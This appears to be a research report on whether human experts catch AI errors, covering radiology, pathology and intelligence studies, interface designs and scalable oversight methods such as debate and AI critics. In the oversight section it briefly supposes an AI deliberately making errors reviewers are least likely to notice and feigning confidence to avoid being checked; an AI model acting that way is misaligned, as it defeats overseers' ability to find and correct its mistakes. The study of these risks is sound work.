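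Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* treats how to verify a language model's compliance with Directive 203 as an open question. One difficulty is that the same input can produce different outputs, so a second analyst may not be able to reproduce the first one's result. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The article argues this without measuring it, but the warning is consistent with the CORA experiment, in which citations seemed to make wrong answers more convincing.

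### The Minab school strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether Maven produced a wrong finding about the school or whether an analyst had a real chance to check it. For example, people may have entered an outdated target that the software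 passed on accurately. Even a confirmed error would be a single case, and calculating a correction rate would also require knowing how many other wrong targets analysts had caught.

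## Which interfaces and explanations help experts catch errors?

Experience only partly protected the clinicians and analysts in these studies from wrong AI findings, and it takes years to acquire. Developers need much less time to change what the software displays. They can add a heatmap or a written explanation, hold back the AI's answer until the expert has answered, or warn the expert that the AI makes mistakes.

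A good design leads experts to reject more wrong findings without rejecting many more right ones. The acceptable trade-off depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a design makes experts spoil one more of every 100 right findings, and the AI is wrong 30% of the time, as in several of the experiments, they must fix at least 2.3 more of every 100 wrong findings to keep the final error rate from rising. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they must fix at least 19 more. A design that just makes people more suspicious can therefore reduce errors in an experiment but increase them in a clinic where the AI is wrong less often.

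### Heatmaps and boxes

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia but the heatmap colours the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with an AI model's ratings. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray the model focused on. For three of the six cases, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other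 three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each kind of help:

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
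| Rating only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Rating and heatmap | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of that. Even this small gain could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A heatmap is also a poor way to expose a rule about age, because it colours a region of the X-ray and the clinician has to guess why that region affected the model's output. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, so few of them would have been looking for such a rule.

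Pesapane and colleagues found a much larger benefit in their 2026 mammography study, where radiologists followed about a third of the deliberately wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category, which made them wrong but plausible. The table shows how often the radiologists followed these altered suggestions.

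| When the radiologist saw the suggestion | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In this study, heatmaps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. The least experienced radiologists benefited most. When they saw the suggestion first, heatmaps reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced still followed about one in six wrong suggestions with heatmaps.

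Heatmaps may help less in practice. The session with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice and had some practice with the AI. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong suggestion seen before deciding were 44% lower with heatmaps, which would correspond to a fall from 36% to roughly 24%. The researchers created the errors by altering the AI's category, but the heatmap may still have reflected its original assessment, so a careful reader could have noticed a mismatch. Jabbour's experiment had no such mismatch, because the biased models' heatmaps and ratings came from the same faulty reasoning.

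On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, accuracy rose from 86.2% when the radiologists worked alone to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the AI, so the heatmaps may have led the radiologists to reject some correct suggestions. At an error rate of 5%, just one extra rejection per 100 correct suggestions would cancel the benefit.

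Other studies have found that heatmaps have little effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* examines software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Users lost slightly more confidence after a wrong prediction if they also saw a heatmap, but the estimates were very uncertain.

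A simpler explanation is a box drawn around the suspicious area. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays for possible lung cancer in four separate sessions. In three of the sessions they saw a simulated AI result, which was wrong for 12 of the X-rays. When the AI wrongly labeled a cancer "normal", the radiologists missed it in 33.0% of readings if the AI gave only a verdict and 20.7% if it also drew boxes on the X-rays it labeled abnormal. Without AI, they missed the same cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the AI wrongly labeled a healthy patient abnormal, they recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 86.0% of readings with only the verdict and 80.5% with the box, compared with 51.4% without AI.

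The clearest benefit was on X-rays that had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on marked images, which left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. However, the AI missed only four cancers, so each percentage comes from 20 readings, and the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes also came last, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

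### Written explanations

Text can convey more than a heatmap's coloured patches, and people prefer it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, and for each one an AI that was right 70% of the time suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. Participants saw the suggestion in four formats, each for a quarter of the X-rays: alone, with a heatmap, with a sentence or two describing the evidence in the image, and with both.

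When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text explanations than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Text seems to have made participants more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

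Participants were most easily misled when the AI drew a wrong conclusion from a mostly accurate description. In these cases, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they read its explanation than if they saw none. An accurate description of a shadow on the lung is persuasive, but several diseases can cause the same shadow.

Participants did not notice that text was misleading them. They ranked the version with text alone highest on average and judged the one with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate, though the same AI made all the suggestions. A hospital that chose an interface based on its doctors' preferences would probably have picked the one that led to the most over-reliance.

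Longer explanations may give the reader more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's errors were real rather than planted by the researchers. The study counted a radiologist as following GPT-4 if their final diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one on its list.

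| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

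The table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. They followed more of the right diagnoses with the reasoning, but there were also more to follow, because GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. That extra case could account for as much as five of the 7.2 points. In cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The reasoning group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, so the format itself may have helped, but the benefit seems to have come mainly from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses.

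The list of five diagnoses did badly, even though doctors normally list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the radiologist stops thinking of other options. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the list, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are more plausible than others.

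In principle, reasoning should still be easier to check than a heatmap. Suppose the AI attributes a liver cyst to a tapeworm infection because the scan shows smaller cysts inside it and the patient keeps sheep. A radiologist can look for the smaller cysts and reread the patient's history, and if either claim is false, the diagnosis loses support. A heatmap would colour the cyst, which the radiologist would examine anyway, and would look much the same if the AI had diagnosed cancer.

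Seeing a model's reasoning helps readers catch a wrong answer only if the reasoning contains a mistake they can see. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest scans with advice from language models. When the model's rationale was of higher quality, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting a wrong one were 1.71 times as high. In one case, the model diagnosed a lump in the chest wall as a synovial sarcoma, a kind of cancer, and supported the diagnosis with a good description of the scan. Four of five readers accepted it, but the lump was a different kind of tumour. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions, perhaps because they knew which other diseases fitted the same description.

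Explanations also take time. In Kayser's experiment, participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. Reading the extra words takes a radiologist about half a minute per case, not including the time spent checking them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

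An expert who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the AI's. Software can enforce this order by hiding the AI's output until the expert enters an answer.

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer seem to resist wrong advice better, but they also resist right advice. In the radiology experiment *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, while radiologists who decide first make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

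*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. One group had to choose a plan and give a reason for it before seeing the AI's plan, which made them less susceptible to misleading advice.

The breast radiologists gained little from reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's suggestion. They followed 36.1% of wrong suggestions when they saw them before deciding, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases when they read the mammogram first. The second figure may understate the problem because it is a share of all 180 cases, including any in which the first reading was already wrong. If about 86% of first readings were correct, as on the unaltered cases, the radiologists abandoned about 39% of their correct readings.

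Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, measured whether cases take longer when physicians write down their own assessment before consulting AI. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to work this way or to consult a version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. Physicians scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning when the AI came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. Before seeing the AI, they scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second. The second figure rose to 723 when the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

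These scores combine cases with good and bad advice. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the physicians had much more to gain from accepting its advice than from catching its errors. With a less accurate AI, deciding first might have led to the higher scores.

The physicians who decided first had to paste their assessment into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering that assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An AI that is given a physician's mistaken assessment may repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it. Developers could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the AI has finished its own.

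A softer version shows advice only when people ask for it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who had to ask for the AI's opinion were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than those who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they made fewer errors on cases the AI got wrong and more on cases it got right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

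### Confidence scores and warnings

An AI's confidence scores can direct an expert's attention to its doubtful findings. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 findings and assigns 98% confidence to 800 of them and 70% to the other 200. If these scores are accurate, 16 of the first group and 60 of the second are wrong. An expert who checks only the doubtful 200 will see 60 of the 76 errors with a fifth of the work. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the same expert will see only about 15.

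Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed dividing the work this way. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team gave AI assistance to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. They gained most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice from the AI made them worse. Rajpurkar therefore suggests that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. In the example above, nobody would then check the 16 errors the AI was confident about.

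In Song's study, readers were much more likely to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones when the model was confident. This may not mean they used the confidence score well, because confident suggestions are more often right and agreeing with them gives good results anyway. The evidence from cases where people saw wrong output is less encouraging. The larynx program gave low confidence scores to all six cancers it missed, but less experienced pathologists still followed it. At Sandia, a score and highlighted terms seemed to make wrong labels more persuasive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists confidence signals among the features that helped clinicians match their trust to the AI's competence, but only 11 of the studies reported such a match.

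A general warning takes only a few seconds to read and needs no information about the individual case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several such warnings in three experiments. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by the proportion of dark and light cells. The disease was invented so that nobody had prior knowledge of it. Participants judged 60 images with an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it.

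Participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. They were also less likely to keep making the AI's characteristic error when they later worked alone. A general message about AI errors and biases also reduced this carry-over. But in the third experiment, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI.

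These participants were not experts, and the task was easy to do unaided, so they could act on the warning as soon as they became suspicious. A pathologist who cannot judge a tissue sample confidently is less able to act on such a warning. Warnings may also discourage people from taking good advice. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after learning its accuracy, however the researchers phrased it. The warning about discrimination in the European Commission's experiment made no apparent difference to bankers and recruiters.

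An overall error rate applies equally to every finding, so experts can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. In the trial of behavioural nudges, the colour-coded ratings of individual recommendations may therefore have helped physicians more than the AI's overall accuracy did.

### Pauses and written reasons

Another way to slow people down is to have them think through, or write down, why they agree or disagree with the AI. Pesapane recommends that radiologists document their impression before they see the AI's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* describes requiring an independent judgement as a form of "cognitive forcing", which can reduce over-reliance. The article also argues that richer explanations can increase over-reliance when people are short of time. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. A pause might therefore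 help, but requiring one on every case would also lengthen the queue that creates the pressure.

How a hospital records disagreement can matter as much as the pause. In one session of the lung cancer experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. When the AI wrongly called a healthy patient's X-ray abnormal, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan in 86.0% of readings if the result would stay on file and 80.5% if it would not. They also missed more cancers when the results would stay on file (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when any disagreement is on record. No patient could sue over these X-rays, so the effect might be stronger in a real hospital.

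A rule that experts must justify every override could therefore discourage them from correcting errors, because agreeing would be both safer and less work. The hospital could instead require a reason for every decision, but this would take much longer. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds and an expert changes 40 findings in 1,000, justifying every decision takes more than eight hours, compared with 20 minutes for the changes alone.

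### Source links, chat and structured displays

A link to the source passage should make a statement quick to check, but people may not open it. Color Health's program cited the sentences behind each extracted fact, but the physician approved one fact every three or four seconds. The CORA experiment suggests that a relevant passage can also lead a physician to accept a wrong answer. A fair test would show clinicians the same right and wrong statements with and without links, and record which links they opened.

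Experts need better tools for checking drafts written with AI, which still contain many errors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of existing studies and found factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, even though documentation quality improved. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving. The time experts spend checking drafts reduces the time savings that hospitals hope for.

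Layout may affect how closely experts read. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult written cases and asked them about other ways of presenting the AI's output. In a chat window, the clinicians typically scanned the answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought, then moved on. They were more critical when a visual display let them inspect and compare parts of the AI's reasoning. They also engaged more deeply with the chat when they had to address the AI as a specialist and give it a formal clinical note, which made them organise the case before asking. The clinicians found voice interfaces disruptive and disliked nested menus and probabilities.

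This study examined behaviour and preferences but did not measure how many wrong answers the clinicians caught. Kayser's participants preferred the display that misled them most, so a design that clinicians like still needs testing with wrong AI output. Displays that let experts edit the AI's features have been tested this way, with mixed results.

### Whether checking is cheaper than redoing the task

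Much of this evidence makes sense if experts check an explanation only when doing so takes less effort than working out the answer themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Loan evaluators were best at judging when to disagree with an algorithm when it seemed to contradict itself, which they could see at a glance. But to check whether a heatmap supports a diagnosis of pneumonia, a clinician has to read the X-ray, just as they would to make the diagnosis themselves.

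In Kayser's study, participants took 36 seconds to judge an X-ray with no explanation and about 7 seconds longer with a written one. Suppose an explanation makes three claims, and each takes 10 seconds to check. Reading the explanation and checking every claim would take 37 seconds, so the doctor might as well ignore it and study the X-ray. If the diagnosis depends on only one claim, reading the explanation and checking that claim would take 17 seconds. Explanations should therefore help most with slow tasks whose results are quick to check, such as finding one decisive sentence in a 300-page patient record. They should help least where experts already judge quickly by eye.

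Checking a single claim is enough only if the diagnosis depends on it. In Song's study, the description of the chest-wall tumour was convincing, but confirming it would not have ruled out other diseases that look the same. Readers would have had something more useful to look for if the explanation had named the most likely alternative and the sign that distinguishes the two diagnoses.

No explanation makes it easy to check that the AI has missed nothing, because the radiologist still has to search the whole image. If Bernstein's result with boxes holds up in a larger study, the interface can still help indirectly by saving radiologists enough effort on marked images that they search the unmarked ones properly.

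## What do the results imply for human oversight at scale?

Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI whose output is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for the problem of difficulty, where the AI may be better at the task than its supervisors. Volume is a serious obstacle even when each check is easy. At about 3.5 seconds per fact, the pace of the physician who reviewed Cancer Copilot's output, one person would need about 970 hours to check a million findings.

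Many proposals divide the AI's work into pieces that a person can judge. In process supervision, people mark each step of an AI's reasoning as right or wrong, and developers train the AI on those marks. Developers can also split a long task into parts that people check separately, for example by having the AI summarise a book one chapter at a time. Or they can have a second AI criticise the first one's answer. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

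*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that debate works only if truthful arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones. The other methods similarly assume that people can recognise a wrong step, a wrong part or a bad criticism. Each of these is an intermediate finding, so the studies of clinicians, loan officers and analysts are relevant to whether people can do this.

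These results may overstate how well reviewers would catch an AI's errors at scale. The errors in those studies were either unintended mistakes by the software or ones planted by researchers. An AI that had learned to get bad work past its reviewers would make the errors they were least likely to notice.

### When review does more harm than good

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors that remain afterwards are fewer than the AI made in the first place. In the notation used earlier, where e is the AI's error rate, c the correction rate and w the wrong-edit rate, this means:

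e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w < e

which simplifies to:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

A reviewer corrects as many findings as they make wrong when e = w / (c + w), where e is the share of the AI's findings that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong findings that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct findings that the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose reviewers correct 70% of wrong findings and spoil 0.1% of right ones, which is about how often the Cancer Copilot physician introduced an error. The break-even error rate for the AI is then 0.001 / 0.701, or about 0.14%. At that rate, reviewers who checked a million findings would fix about 1,000 and spoil about 1,000. If the AI made fewer errors, they would spoil more findings than they fixed.

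Few AI systems are that accurate, but the break-even point can be much higher. Two of the medical experiments provide enough data to calculate it. In the table, w is the share of correct AI answers that the expert still followed with a wrong one.

| | c | w | Break-even error rate | AI's actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians advised by CORA | 34% | 10.4% | 24% | 12.5% |
| Pathologists diagnosing lung tissue | 22% | 6.6% | 23% | 2.3% |

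Both systems made fewer errors than the break-even rate, so the experts were less accurate than the AI alone.

Cancer Copilot's wrong-edit rate was much lower than CORA's, probably in part because the AI's answer stood unless the physician changed it. CORA's users had already given their own answer and had to change it to benefit from the advice. Making the AI's finding the default should therefore reduce wrong edits, but it may also reduce corrections, because the AI's errors then stand unless someone changes them.

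The formula gives all errors equal weight. If each error that reviewers fix would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the break-even point in the first example falls from 0.14% to 0.014%. The formula also omits the cost of the reviewers' time.

### Ninety findings in one case

A low error rate per finding can still leave most cases with an error somewhere. Cancer Copilot extracted about 90 facts for each breast cancer run. At a 2% error rate, a case would contain 1.8 errors on average, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.98^90, or about 16%.

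If reviewers correct 70% of the errors and wrongly edit 0.1% of the right findings, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.7% (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001). The table shows the resulting error rate for this and other correction rates, all with the same wrong-edit rate.

| Correction rate | Average errors per case | Chance of an error-free case |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.8 | 16% |
| 33% | 1.3 | 27% |
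| 70% | 0.63 | 53% |
| 100% | 0.09 | 92% |

At a correction rate of 70%, review removes about two-thirds of the errors, but nearly half of the cases still contain at least one. Even reviewers who corrected every wrong finding would leave an error in 8% of cases, because they would occasionally change a right finding to a wrong one. Longer tasks are more likely to contain an error. If an AI agent took 1,000 steps and each had a 0.7% chance of still being wrong after review, the chance of getting them all right would be below 0.1%. Not every error matters, since a wrong fact may not affect the final answer.

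These percentages assume that errors are independent, which they often won't be. If a program misreads one pathology report, it may get the tumour's type, size and stage wrong together. If 30% of cases contain six errors each and the rest contain none, the average is still 1.8 errors per case, but 70% of cases are error-free before anyone reviews them.

Reviewers' mistakes may cluster too. If a reviewer notices the misread report in 70% of the affected cases and then fixes all six facts, 91% of cases end up error-free, assuming the reviewer makes no wrong edits. If the reviewer instead has a separate 70% chance of catching each fact, only about 74% of cases end up error-free. The average number of errors left is the same either way, so a hospital would need to know how the errors are spread across cases as well as how many there are.

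### Why better AI may mean worse checking

Reviewers who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking. In the experiments by Matzen and colleagues, workers tended to correct a smaller share of errors when the AI was more accurate. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) also write in *First, do NOHARM* that people are more likely to accept a medical language model's errors without noticing them when the model is generally right.

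The errors may also become harder to catch. Developers can most easily find and fix the obvious ones, such as the misread abbreviation in the Kenyan audit, so more of the remaining errors will be plausible.

Suppose a new model reduces the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the correction rate falls from 70% to 20%. With a wrong-edit rate of 0.1%, the break-even point rises to 0.5%, which matches the new model's error rate, so reviewers now spoil as many findings as they fix. The final error rate still falls, from 0.7% to 0.5%. A lower correction rate therefore doesn't justify keeping a worse model, though it may be a reason to stop relying on the reviewers.

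### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the task itself if AI does most of it for them. In the best-known study of this, the 2025 Polish one mentioned earlier, endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth after their centres introduced AI. This matters for oversight because endoscopists need the same skill to find growths the AI misses.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the software's signal, which would be easier to reverse. Vicente and Matute found some experimental support for a lasting effect of this kind. People who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its characteristic error after they stopped using it.

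Hospitals could have clinicians handle a random share of cases without AI. This would keep them in practice and provide an up-to-date baseline for their unaided performance, but it would use up some of the time that AI saves.

### Reviewers who are weaker than the system

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve on an AI's results, covering 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy on decisions but improve results on content creation.

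Several later results fit this pattern, including those for CORA and lung pathology. The AI is also increasingly more capable than the person checking it. Wu and colleagues compared language models with ten internal medicine physicians on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on a measure of how well recommendations avoided harm. The physicians wrote their own plans without AI, so the study did not test how well they would correct the model's. But the result suggests that a generalist may often be less able to judge a plan than the system that produced it.

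A weaker reviewer can still help by catching errors that the AI's own answers reveal. Recchia and colleagues had 192 members of the public answer difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language with help from GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Each person answered four questions, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly three. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the AI, compared with 75% for the AI.

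In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the AI had answered the question wrong beforehand. In 40 of these, the participant led the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. In another 20, the AI simply gave the right answer this time.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that participants had probably done well partly by answering the questions they knew and leaving the rest to the AI. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. Loan officers' soft information may give them a more lasting advantage.

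### Sending only doubtful cases to people

If people are better than the AI on some cases, they can concentrate on those cases. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini model. An AI fact-checker judged whether each sentence was accurate and was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers doing the same job were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

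The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of judgements that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the workers could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found.

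This is one of the clearest cases in which people improved on an AI that was better than they were overall. But the method is limited, because only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 doubtful sentences. Nobody checked the other 125, which made up roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best version. A deceptive AI could also keep an error from being checked by appearing confident about it.

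The workers' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. When they saw only the evidence, they were more accurate when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and no less accurate when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lower than that of unaided workers when it was wrong.

By a later round, the workers had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate. A company that tests its interface on new reviewers could therefore misjudge how it will affect them a few months later.

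### AI proofreaders

Another approach is to have a second AI look for errors before a person does. Its main advantage is that it can point out omissions, which reviewers find hard to notice.

Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 as a proofreader. Experts planted 64 errors, including omissions, confusions of left and right, and wrong units, in 50 emergency radiology reports, then mixed those reports with 50 error-free ones. Twelve radiologists checked the same reports for errors.

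| Reader | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Residents (4) | 36–53% |
| Attending radiologists (4) | 66–70% |
| Senior radiologists (4) | 72–94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with basic instructions | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with six example reports | 84% |

The examples mattered most for omissions. The model found three of the 12 omissions with basic instructions and all 12 after seeing the six examples. A hospital could therefore get very different results from the same model depending on how it wrote the instructions.

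The model flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of those. A radiologist using it would therefore have to recheck about one report in four, and 43% of the flags would be false. About a fifth of the false flags still led to suggestions that could have made the report clearer. This test did not measure how many errors the model missed.

The proofreader read only the text, so it could detect a report that described a fracture in the left hand and then diagnosed one in the right, but not a fracture that the radiologist had overlooked in the image. The study also tested the model alone. If radiologists reviewed its flags, they would again be checking an AI's intermediate findings, and might dismiss correct flags or accept incorrect ones.

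### What happens when people use AI critics

Recent experiments with AI assistance for reviewers have had mixed results. One of the more encouraging is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns debt cases where the defendant has not responded. A reviewer must check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements before the court rules. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate when an AI assistant pointed them to relevant passages, and checked most requirements 24% to 34% faster.

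Critics can also change what people consider an error. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers looked for mistakes in AI-generated video advertisements. When they could see AI judges' findings, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When the findings were hidden, reviewers marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average. The gap is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because one is a majority verdict and the other an average. The findings may have drawn attention to real defects or led reviewers to report false ones. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

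Adding more critics helps less if they notice the same things. Suppose each of three critics catches 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2.7% of errors, but if they all miss the same ones, they still miss 30%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. Most of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so the AI reviewers were still a useful addition to a human panel.

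Using different models reduces this overlap. Wu and colleagues had one model give medical advice and others revise it to remove potential harm. The best groups of three scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the best single models, and groups that combined models from different companies tended to do better.

Debate is meant to help when the judge cannot evaluate the answer directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

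People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when they questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Debate therefore seems to help people abandon false beliefs. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements, and far below what a supervisor would need to approve a medical treatment. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3%.

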